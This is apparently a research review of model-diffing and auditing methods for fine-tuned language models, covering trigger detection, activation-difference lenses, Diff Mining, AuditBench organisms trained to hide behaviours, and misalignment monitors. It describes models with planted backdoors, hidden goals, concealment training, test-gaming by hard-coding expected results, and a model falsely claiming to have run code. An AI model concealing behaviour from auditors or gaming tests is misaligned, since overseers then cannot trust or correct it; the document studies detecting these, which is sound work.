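$F_1$ combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, with recall, the share of trigger prompts that the latent flags. The table gives the best latent's score in four layers, for dictionaries of 30,720 latents.

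| Layer | Crosscoder, LoRA | Difference SAE, LoRA | Crosscoder, full fine-tuning | Difference SAE, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 18 | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 22 | 0.022 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 26 | 0.016 | 0.396 | 0.235 | 0.400 |

An $F_1$ of 0.40 is the highest possible score here. Kumar counts a latent as active on the 5% of prompts where it scores highest, which is 125 prompts. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, recall is only $125/500 = 0.25$, so with perfect precision $F_1$ is $2 \times 1 \times 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40$. The difference SAE therefore had a latent whose 125 highest readings all came from trigger prompts. A smaller version with 3,840 latents did equally well in layer 18. The score doesn't measure how the latent responds to the other 375 trigger prompts, because the threshold excludes them.

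Kumar's explanation is that the trigger's signal is strong in the difference between the two models' activations but faint in the full activations. The difference amounted to 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer. A crosscoder also has to reconstruct the rest, so the signal competes for space in its dictionary with everything else in the text. The same neglect of small changes led to the Delta-Crosscoder.

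I'd expect that to explain part of the gap, but the crosscoders' scores are too low for it to be the whole story.

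## The case for open search without a dictionary

A dictionary helps an auditor break a complicated change into parts. If fine-tuning moves a model mostly in one direction, there is little to break down, and the auditor can try to translate that direction into words directly.

### Translating the activation shift into words

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, search without a dictionary using a method they call the activation difference lens. They run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, record the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each sample, and take the difference between the two models. Averaging over the samples gives one activation shift for each of the five positions. The method needs neither the fine-tuning data nor a guess about what it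 contained.

Two tools turn a shift into tokens. The logit lens borrows the model's own last step. A language model finishes by giving every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which is the dot product of the rescaled final activation with a vector $u_v$ for that token. The logit lens applies the same step to the shift $\bar{\delta}$:

$$\text{score}(v) = u_v \cdot \text{norm}(\bar{\delta})$$

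Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The tokens whose vectors point most nearly along the shift get the highest scores.

Patchscope gives the model a prompt containing several tokens, each repeated after an arrow. The experimenter replaces the activation at the last position with a multiple of the shift. The model then continues the pattern by predicting tokens for whatever the shift represents.

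For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned tokens such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". Across all the models tested, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the fine-tuning. Steering the fine-tuned model with the shift also made its answers resemble the training data. The cat-preferring model from the subliminal learning experiments had been trained only on number sequences, but when the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

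To measure how much this helps an auditor, Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it what the fine-tuning had been for. They used 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six hid a secret word while giving hints about it, and one was the cat model. The agent could ask both models a limited number of questions. A second language model then graded its answer from 1 to 5.

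| Agent | Organisms with grade 2 or higher | Organisms with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| With the lens, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Grade 2 is a low bar. For a false-fact model, the agent only had to name the topic, such as baking cakes. For emergent misalignment, it had to name the topic of the training data or notice that the advice was bad. The lens results alone revealed the bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six models with emergent misalignment.

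So the lens is best at revealing what the training data was about. That helps an outside auditor who receives a model without its dataset. A developer who has the dataset already knows the topic and worries more about side effects that aren't apparent from the data.

### Why the signal is so clear

Surprisingly, a model fine-tuned on cakes represents cakes even while reading the first words of a random web page. Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about cakes, the model can predict the examples a little better by always representing "cake", and the data contain no unrelated text on which this would make its predictions worse.

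They tested this by undoing the shift while the fine-tuned model read text:

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^\top}{\lVert \bar{\delta} \rVert^2}$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the part of an activation that lies along the shift. If the shift points along the first axis, the base activation is $(2, 5)$, and the fine-tuned activation is $(6, 4)$, then $\tilde{h}$ is $(2, 4)$, with its first entry from the base activation and its second from the fine-tuned one.

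Undoing the shift made the fine-tuning documents harder to predict in all three models. In the Qwen and Llama models, it also made ordinary web text easier to predict, as one would expect if the shift came from overfitting. In the Gemma model, it made web text slightly harder to predict, but so did undoing other, unrelated differences.

If overfitting causes the traces, more varied training data should weaken them. Minder, Slocum and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added web text. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. The models mostly still learned the false facts, though the Llama model learned them less well.

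Broad chat training left few or no readable traces, and training vision-language models for a specialised domain left weaker ones. But comparing a purely pretrained model with a chat model that had later learned a false fact still revealed that fact, because the narrow final training stood out against the changes from chat training.

This limits what tests on narrow model organisms can show, and Minder, Slocum and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when training them. A method that finds the cake facts may have found a trace that realistic fine-tuning would not leave. Kassem and colleagues' ten organisms were of the same four kinds, so the near tie between their Delta-Crosscoder and the lens may show mainly that the targets were easy. The problem also applies to trait vectors, since Nghiem and colleagues measure drift on neutral prompts after narrow fine-tuning,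 and some of that drift may be the same always-on trace.

### Counting the tokens that became more likely

*Diff Mining* is a search for traces that survive this dilution. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ignore the activations and compare the logits that the two models give to each possible next token. For a piece of text $x$ and a token $v$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

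A token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant shared by all tokens at that point in the text. Ranking tokens by $\Delta^v$ therefore orders them by how many times more probable fine-tuning made them. If "cake" goes from one chance in 100,000 to one in 10,000, its logit difference is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ higher than that of a token whose probability stayed the same. That can put "cake" near the top of the list, even though the model would still write it there so rarely that someone reading its answers would miss the change.

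With their default settings, Kocher and colleagues take the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which makes 30,000 contexts. In each one they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and then they count how many lists each token appears in:

$$s(v) = \sum_{n,t} \mathbb{1}\left[v \in S^{(n,t)}\right]$$

where $S^{(n,t)}$ is the list for position $t$ of text $n$. The 100 tokens with the highest counts are the result. Vocabularies usually have more than 100,000 tokens, so a token that appeared at random would be on fewer than 0.1% of the lists.

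They compared this with the lens on a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on the cake facts, at dilutions of up to two web texts per fine-tuning document. Diff Mining produced a larger share of relevant tokens at every dilution, and an agent that saw the tokens got higher grades. But the comparison covers only one small model and one topic, and it used the logit-lens version of the lens, although Minder, Slocum and colleagues had found that Patchscope works better.

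A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training. One belief is that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. One pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of them. "Kotlin" appeared on 14.9% of the lists and matches a belief about code in that programming language. "Chocolate" appeared on 12.5%, and the names of several chemical elements matched a belief about quoting atomic numbers. "AI" ranked first, which fits the theme that all 52 beliefs share.

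Some of the matches are loose. Kocher and colleagues pair the token "math" with the belief that reward models like answers telling the user that maths can be difficult, but nobody could infer that belief from the token without already having the list of beliefs. An auditor would learn which subjects to ask about but would still have to discover how the model behaves on them.

The choice of text also matters. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish, and school maths problems brought up "odds", which matches a belief about probabilities. An auditor who used only English web text would have missed both. The method can also turn up distractions, such as the pornographic terms that often appeared in the rankings when Kocher and colleagues diluted the cake documents with web text. Chat training may have suppressed these terms, and the web text may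 have brought them back.

If fine-tuning changed several things, one ranking mixes them together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues arrange the largest increases in a table $M$, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and use non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate it:

$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ holds the strength of each group in each context. No entry can be negative, so groups can only add to one another. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding terms. A third was almost entirely fragments in capitals from the headings of the synthetic documents. The groups form a small dictionary, but there are only five, and each is a list of readable tokens.

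### Comparing only the answers

Diff Mining requires logits and a shared vocabulary. An auditor who can only send prompts to two commercial models and read the replies has neither. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two ways of doing open search under this restriction.

Both methods start by giving two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the simpler one, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, a program groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives harmful advice". The other method passes all the answers through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and finds the latents that are active more often on one model's answers. This differs from the dictionary diffing in earlier sections because the SAE describes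 the text of the answers, not the activations of the models being compared.

For each hypothesis $h$, a judge model looked at 500 new pairs of answers. It gave a pair 1 if the described behaviour was stronger in the predicted model, −1 if it was stronger in the other, and 0 if it appeared in neither. Kempf and colleagues computed

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\#\{J \neq 0\}}{500}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\#\{J = 1\}}{\#\{J \neq 0\}}$$

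where $J$ is the judge's verdict. Reporting the two separately matters for rare behaviour. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%. In other words, it applied to only 17 of the 500 pairs and was right every time.

The methods had similar accuracy and frequency in all three comparisons, which also included a Gemma model and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The language-model method gave more abstract descriptions. For example, it reported that one Gemini version used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language-model method detected that the Qwen model's answers had shortened from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method was better at identifying specific patterns, such as a preference for "aggressive" growth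 strategies.

Both methods missed the behaviour that mattered in the Gemma model, which had learned to assume that the user is female. They did report shorter and sometimes garbled answers, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues later found that none of the answers showed the assumption, since few of the prompts gave the model a reason to refer to the user's gender. Comparing the answers therefore could not have revealed it. Projections, dictionaries or the lens might still find it in the activations, although Kempf and colleagues did not test this.

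An agent that chooses its own prompts can do better than a fixed set of prompts. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that agents comparing two models outperformed agents questioning one model when the change in behaviour was subtle. But when the comparing agents were tested on a model organism with a secret behaviour, they found other differences from the base model and missed the intended one. The researchers attribute this to the organism, whose training had evidently changed other things more visibly.

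### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench, with its 56 Llama models, allows a broader comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built an auditing agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questions a target model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any is right. They ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

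Three of the extra tools change how the agent prompts the model. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. User sampling has it write the user's next message. Prefilling supplies the first words of the answer, and the model writes the rest. Sheshadri and colleagues also made a scaffolded version of each, in which a second language model writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results.

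| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools use neither activations nor the base model, which is good evidence that an auditor should try varied prompting early. But the gains came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger of the two kinds of training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 lowered it.

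Tools that read or change activations did worse than the scaffolded tools, and the SAE tool helped little on any kind of model. The SAE tool ran the fine-tuned model on 50 general questions, took the 50 highest-scoring latents at each token, and kept the positions where those latents shared a theme.

This does not test dictionary diffing, because the tool doesn't use the base model. Suppose that a latent for questions about AI scores 30 in both models, while a latent for hostility to regulation rises from 0.5 in the base model to 4 in the fine-tuned one. Sorting by the fine-tuned model's scores ranks the AI latent first. Subtracting the base model's scores gives 0 for the AI latent and 3.5 for the hostility latent, which is the one the auditor needs. The result is therefore evidence only against listing the most active latents.

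Even this limited tool sometimes helped. For models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, the agent discovered opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the SAE tool, and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. The SAE tool's latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy.

### When good evidence does not help the agent

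Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested on their own but did not make the agent more successful. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and attribute it to three of the agent's habits.

In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without scaffolding, the agent never used it. The tool would have exposed several of the behaviours in the document-trained models, since the scaffolded version reliably did so, but the agent with the plain version discovered those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

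A tool could also distract the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that received transcripts from Petri, an automated tester with its own standard scenarios, asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without them. Half of the agents with transcripts used their questions to follow up on concerns from Petri, such as self-preservation.

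An agent could also have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One organism cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE tool returned a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

The gap makes success rates from different studies hard to compare. A success rate measures the tool and the agent together, and Minder, Slocum and colleagues used GPT-5 as their agent while Sheshadri and colleagues used a smaller model. Stronger agents may need less scaffolding. Tools also differ in how much work they leave to the user. A user can easily think of follow-up questions from a list of tokens such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate", but has to do a good deal of sorting first when given 50 latents per token.

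### Removing the training that hides a behaviour

A second round of training taught the AuditBench models to conceal their behaviour. An auditor with both sets of weights could try to undo that training and then ask the model about its behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026), a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, introduces a method for this called SVD rank truncation.

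Any matrix of weight changes $\Delta W$ can be written as a sum of simple pieces, through the singular value decomposition (SVD):

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$$

Each piece responds to one input direction $v_i$ and writes along one output direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. For each matrix, the method keeps only the largest piece, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, and adds it to the base model.

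*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* gives the reasoning in terms of stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths of a matrix's pieces divided by the largest square. For strengths of 10, 4 and 2, it is $(100 + 16 + 4)/100 = 1.2$, so one piece accounts for most of the sum. The researchers examined an AuditBench adapter in which most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. They guessed that the largest piece holds the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones hold the training against confessing.

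Researchers gave each truncated model 15 prompts designed to elicit a confession, then had GPT-5 make ten guesses from the replies. GPT-5 succeeded on 85% to 98% of attempts with the document-trained models but only 18% to 38% with the conversation-trained ones, which is about the rate an agent achieves by chatting.

The most likely reason is that truncation can only restore a willingness to confess that the model once had. Before they were trained not to confess, models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and models trained on conversations 10.5%. A model that learned a habit from examples may have it without being able to describe it. The method also did badly on behaviours that depend on context, such as inserting flaws when writing reward functions.

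The way AuditBench was built probably helps too. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour and the concealment as two separate LoRA adapters and then added them together, so the total change is a sum of two parts. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't build the change from separate parts like this. On the model with 52 beliefs about reward models, whose weight changes have a higher stable rank, keeping one piece revealed none of the beliefs, and keeping two or three pieces revealed three beliefs.

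The ICML paper's other method, adversarial decoding, works on the logits while the model writes. Methods of this kind typically choose each token using something like

$$\ell^v = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \alpha\left(\ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \ell^v_{\text{reference}}\right)$$

so a token that fine-tuning made slightly more likely becomes much more likely. This uses the same differences as Diff Mining but produces sentences, which are easier to interpret than a list of tokens. The risk is that a large $\alpha$ garbles the text before a rare token appears.

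Adversarial decoding performed as well as SVD rank truncation on AuditBench. It also works without the base model, because the reference can be the fine-tuned model itself, prompted to behave safely. An auditor who receives only the final model can therefore still use it.

### Testing how easily a behaviour comes back

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, from November 2026, avoids confession altogether. The auditor fine-tunes the suspect model a little further on blatant examples of a behaviour, while allowing only a random 3% to 25% of the LoRA weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up under this handicap, while one that lacks it should struggle. The measure is

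$$R = \frac{e(M_p)}{e(M_1)}$$

where $e(M_p)$ is a judge's score for the behaviour after training with a fraction $p$ of the weights, and $e(M_1)$ is the score after training with all of them. The fraction has to be in the right range, because too few weights learn nothing and too many let any model learn the behaviour.

The researchers tried this on seven AuditBench models built from Qwen3-14B. For the model that opposes AI regulation, for example, they wrote answers that dismiss internal safety checks and urge companies to release powerful models quickly. They deliberately made these answers related to the hidden behaviour but not the same as it, and 200 such examples were enough. The AuditBench models picked up the related behaviours more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the weights could change.

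All seven had been fine-tuned before and the original had not, so some of the difference could come from earlier fine-tuning in general. The researchers' own smaller organisms partly address this concern, because each learned faster than a control trained on the same kind of prompts without the bad behaviour.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run. With 5% of the weights trainable, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for recommending hard drugs and for lashing out at the user, two behaviours that a large search for prompts had failed to provoke.

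This method needs no dictionary or trigger, but it is not an open search, because the auditor has to suspect a behaviour specifically enough to write examples of it, much as an auditor using trait vectors has to name the trait. It would be most useful after a tool like Diff Mining has suggested a behaviour to test for. The researchers have not measured its false negative or false positive rates, and a positive result does not identify the prompts that elicit the behaviour.

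## Which method detects a change more reliably

Most of the evidence so far consists of individual successes, such as a latent that steers a model into misbehaviour or a list of tokens that reveals the fine-tuning topic. Comparing the methods' reliability requires running several detectors on the same fine-tuned models and counting every miss and false alarm. Nghiem and colleagues ran such a test on their 468 checkpoints, 217 of which were dangerous.

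### Several detectors on the same checkpoints

The checkpoints come from 36 runs covering four models, three seeds and three datasets not used for calibration. One dataset contains risky financial advice and another contains subtly wrong professional advice, and all 24 runs on these two became dangerous. The third contains number sequences with negative associations, and all 12 runs on it stayed safe.

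Each detector takes some measurement of the checkpoint, such as its seven trait readings, and uses a regression model fitted to the calibration runs to predict the percentage of misaligned answers. It raises an alarm if the prediction is above 6%. Besides the random forest, Nghiem and colleagues tried ridge regression, which fits a linear relationship, and gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

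The table shows selected results. The "evil" vector follows the persona-vector method. The PCA directions come from principal component analysis of the activation shifts in a model's calibration runs, so they need no named traits. The SAE features are the changes in the latents of a small sparse autoencoder.

| Measurement | Regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
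|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait vectors | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait vectors | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| "Evil" vector | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven PCA directions | Ridge | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Size of the activation shift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| SAE features | Ridge | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| SAE features | Gradient boosting | 41.9% | 2.0% | 0.975 |
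| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

With a random forest, the seven-trait monitor missed four dangerous checkpoints and raised five false alarms. The evil vector raised far more false alarms, 64, and missed eight dangerous checkpoints. Its miss rate is not clearly worse, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0% to 9.9% for the vector and 0.4% to 3.6% for the monitor).

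The 2.0% false alarm rate makes the method look a little better than it is, because 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints come from the number-sequence runs, which moved the models only slightly. All five false alarms were among the other 95, the early checkpoints of runs that later became dangerous, so the rate there was 5.3%. But an alarm shortly before a run turns dangerous shouldn't really count as a mistake.

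Much of the monitor's lead depends on the choice of regression. With ridge regression, the seven traits had a lower AUROC than the seven PCA directions. With either tree-based regression (random forest or gradient boosting), the traits had the higher AUROC, and the PCA directions missed 49% to 59% of dangerous checkpoints, probably because the trees overfit to the calibration runs. With ridge regression, 33 of the PCA directions' 39 misses came from a single model, Qwen. When Nghiem and colleagues cross-validated on the calibration data, gradient boosting had a higher AUROC than the random forest (0.916 against 0.889), but an auditor who chose it for that reason would have had a false positive rate of 11.6% on the test runs.

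Gradient boosting on the SAE features reached an AUROC of 0.975, close to the monitor's and well above the evil vector's, yet it missed 41.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. It must have ranked the checkpoints in nearly the right order but predicted percentages that were too low for the 6% threshold.

The labels are also somewhat noisy. Each checkpoint's misalignment rate comes from at most 72 answers, so a single answer can change the label. With all 72 graded, a checkpoint counts as dangerous at five misaligned answers (6.9%) but not at four (5.6%). To check whether the result depends on the grader, GPT-4o, Nghiem and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the same answers, and it agreed on which of the 36 final checkpoints were dangerous. They also wrote a separate safety test with 140 other prompts, and the monitor agreed with its verdicts on 96.4% of checkpoints. The monitor again did worst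 on Qwen, missing 21% of the checkpoints that the safety test counted as dangerous.

### Seven other directions

A detector with seven readings might beat one with a single reading just because it has more information. To check, Nghiem and colleagues replaced the traits with seven style directions built in a similar way (verbosity, formality, technicality, humour, concreteness, warmth and creativity), and then with seven random perpendicular directions. Using a random forest each time, the detector missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints with the style directions and 43.9% with the random ones (averaged over ten draws), compared with 1.8% with the traits.

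Random directions caught more than half of the dangerous checkpoints because they roughly measure how far the model has moved. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically picks up about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$ of the length of any shift. That reading is small, but every checkpoint is run on the same 115 prompts, so there is no sampling noise to hide it. The exact size of the shift missed only 24.0% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the style directions were a worse guide than size alone. The seven trait vectors benefit from pointing in relevant directions.

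Detection doesn't require many directions if they are relevant. When Nghiem and colleagues kept only the honesty vector, the random forest missed six of 217 dangerous checkpoints (2.8%), though they report no false positive rate for this experiment. So the evil vector probably did worse more because of the persona-vector recipe or the smaller set of test prompts (20 instead of 115) than because it is a single direction.

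Dropping traits from the detector is risky. Harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness were the three traits with the best worst-case result on the calibration runs. On the test runs, a detector using only these traits missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every dangerous Llama checkpoint.

### When the alarm sounds

The monitor usually gave no advance warning of misbehaviour. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, its first alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6%. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. The longest lead was on financial advice, where the Llama runs had ten steps' warning on average and the Mistral and Gemma runs had none.

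Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitor to each checkpoint's current misalignment rate, so a perfect monitor would cross the threshold exactly when the behaviour did. An auditor who wanted early warning could instead fit the readings to the misalignment rate 20 or 50 steps later. This might work, because Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent rising in models trained on 5% bad advice, whose behaviour score was still zero. But those were different finished models, and it is still unclear whether the latent also rises before the behaviour within a single training run.

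### A weak dictionary

The SAE in this test was much weaker than the ones auditors would use. It had 256 latents for activations of 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, although a dictionary is meant to have many more latents than dimensions. The SAEs in the emergent misalignment studies had between 131,000 and 2.1 million latents. Nghiem and colleagues trained the SAE in this test from scratch on a small sample of the base model's activations, which took a few seconds per model.

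They also gave the SAE only the average activation over the 115 prompts. A latent stays at zero until its input passes a cut-off, so a rare concept can be lost in the average. Suppose a latent subtracts 5 from its input and outputs zero if the result is negative. If the input is 25 on one prompt in a hundred and 0 on the rest, the latent's average output is $(25 - 5)/100 = 0.2$. But the average input is only 0.25, so the latent outputs 0 if the SAE is applied to the average. When the OpenAI team and others do dictionary diffing, they compute the latents for each token and then average them.

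Finally, the regression had 256 readings to fit on 156 calibration checkpoints per model, all from only 12 runs, which risks overfitting. The comparison favoured the SAE in one respect, because for this baseline and most others the main results show whichever regression missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints on the test data, and an auditor could not make that choice in advance.

The test suits trait vectors, and a larger dictionary would not have changed that. Every detector learned from runs with known misalignment rates, so the experiment measures how well each set of readings predicts a danger that has already been defined and measured. The financial and professional advice also resembles the bad medical advice in the calibration runs, and the monitor does much worse when those runs contain nothing like the new danger. Nghiem and colleagues chose their seven traits with this kind of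 danger in mind. Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to lose on tasks like this one, where the concept is an input.

### Good dictionaries on known concepts

Better dictionaries have also performed worse than other methods when the concept was known. The main evidence is two benchmarks from 2025. After their publication, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

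In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they trained ordinary classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token, and others on the SAE latents that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They then picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, with and without the SAE classifiers among the options. When the SAE classifiers were included, one was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without them.

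SAEs did not help with scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled training data, even though a ready-made list of concepts ought to be useful there. On eight tasks where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, the SAE classifiers often did worse than plain logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, so it evidently represented the English phrase. This is worrying for audits, because a detector calibrated on old fine-tuning runs has to work on new ones.

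*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested how well various methods recognise a concept in a passage of text, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma models. A language model wrote 144 labelled training examples per concept. The AUROCs below are averages over the four combinations of model and layer.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.940 |
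| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Counting words | 0.914 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 |

The best method is the one used to build trait vectors. The most useful result for an auditor is the gap between the two SAE rows. The 500 concepts came from the published labels of the SAE's own latents, so the dictionary supposedly contained all of them, yet the latent with the right label was a poor detector. Using labelled examples to choose the latent closed most of the gap to the best method, so the labels were a large part of the problem. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. An auditor who searches a dictionary for latents labelled "deception" may do much worse than one who ranks latents by how they respond to examples of deception. The test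 is also fairly easy, since counting words does about as well as the best latent.

Wu and colleagues found that SAEs were also worse than difference vectors at steering, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses AxBench's ratings on Gemma 2 9B to argue that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

Newer SAEs have improved detection only slightly. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beats earlier SAEs on one standard benchmark, but only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. Larger dictionaries don't seem to help much either. Kantamneni and colleagues found little difference between dictionaries of 16,000 and a million latents, and better results when more latents were active per token. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that an SAE with 262,000 latents, 259 of them active on average, did worse at recognising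 spam than one with 16,000 latents and 408 active. All of these dictionaries were far larger than the 256 latents in Nghiem and colleagues' test, so a larger dictionary could still have helped there, though it would probably not have overtaken the trait vectors.

Peng and colleagues explain why SAEs do worse at detection than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An SAE only approximates the activation, so its latents contain less information, and a classifier can find the relevant direction in the activation without them. A dictionary can help only when there are no labelled examples or nobody knows which concept to label.

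Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, measured how much accuracy detectors lose without labels. Their detectors use SAE latents, are trained only on safe prompts, and flag whatever looks unusual. On six models, they recognised unsafe prompts with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a classifier trained on labelled unsafe prompts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, had the lowest scores. A standard anomaly detector without an SAE did about as well on most of the models, so the shortfall comes mainly from the missing labels. These detectors judge prompts rather than fine-tuned models, but an auditor who has no calibration runs for a fine-tuned model similarly lacks labelled examples.

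### The statistical price of not guessing

Even if a dictionary is perfect, a search through its thousands of latents will find some that appear to have changed, or to match a concept, by luck. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that SAEs still recognised concepts well when core parts of them were random and untrained, because among tens of thousands of latents some will match a concept by chance.

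The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each latent, which takes more data. To calculate how much more, suppose an auditor runs both models on $n$ prompts, takes the difference between their readings along some direction on each prompt, and averages the differences. If fine-tuning changed the average reading by $\Delta$, and the differences have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across prompts, the average difference is $\Delta\sqrt{n}/\sigma$ standard errors from zero.

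Testing one direction at the usual 5% significance level requires an average at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that bar 80% of the time, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, which makes a combined $z$ of 2.80. Solving for the number of prompts gives

$$n = \left(\frac{z\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

If the change is half a standard deviation, $n$ is $(2.80/0.5)^2 \approx 31$.

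Testing a dictionary of 20,480 latents (five for each of 4,096 dimensions) at the same 5% level would produce about 1,000 false alarms even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to 4.71 standard errors and the combined $z$ to 5.55. The table gives the number of prompts needed to detect the same change of half a standard deviation.

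| Directions tested | Combined $z$ | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 31 |
| 7 (Nghiem and colleagues' traits) | 3.53 | 50 |
| 12,688 (Amjith and colleagues' words) | 5.46 | 119 |
| 20,480 | 5.55 | 123 |
| 2.1 million (the GPT-4o dictionary) | 6.42 | 165 |

Searching 20,480 latents takes about four times as many prompts as testing one well-aimed direction, and searching 2.1 million takes about five times as many. The number of prompts grows this slowly because the required evidence depends on roughly the logarithm of the number of tests. In the theoretical bound that Chen and colleagues derive for their detectors, the required number of examples also grows with the logarithm of the dictionary's size. Whether the directions have names doesn't affect the number of prompts, so testing a list of 12,688 words takes nearly as many as searching a dictionary.

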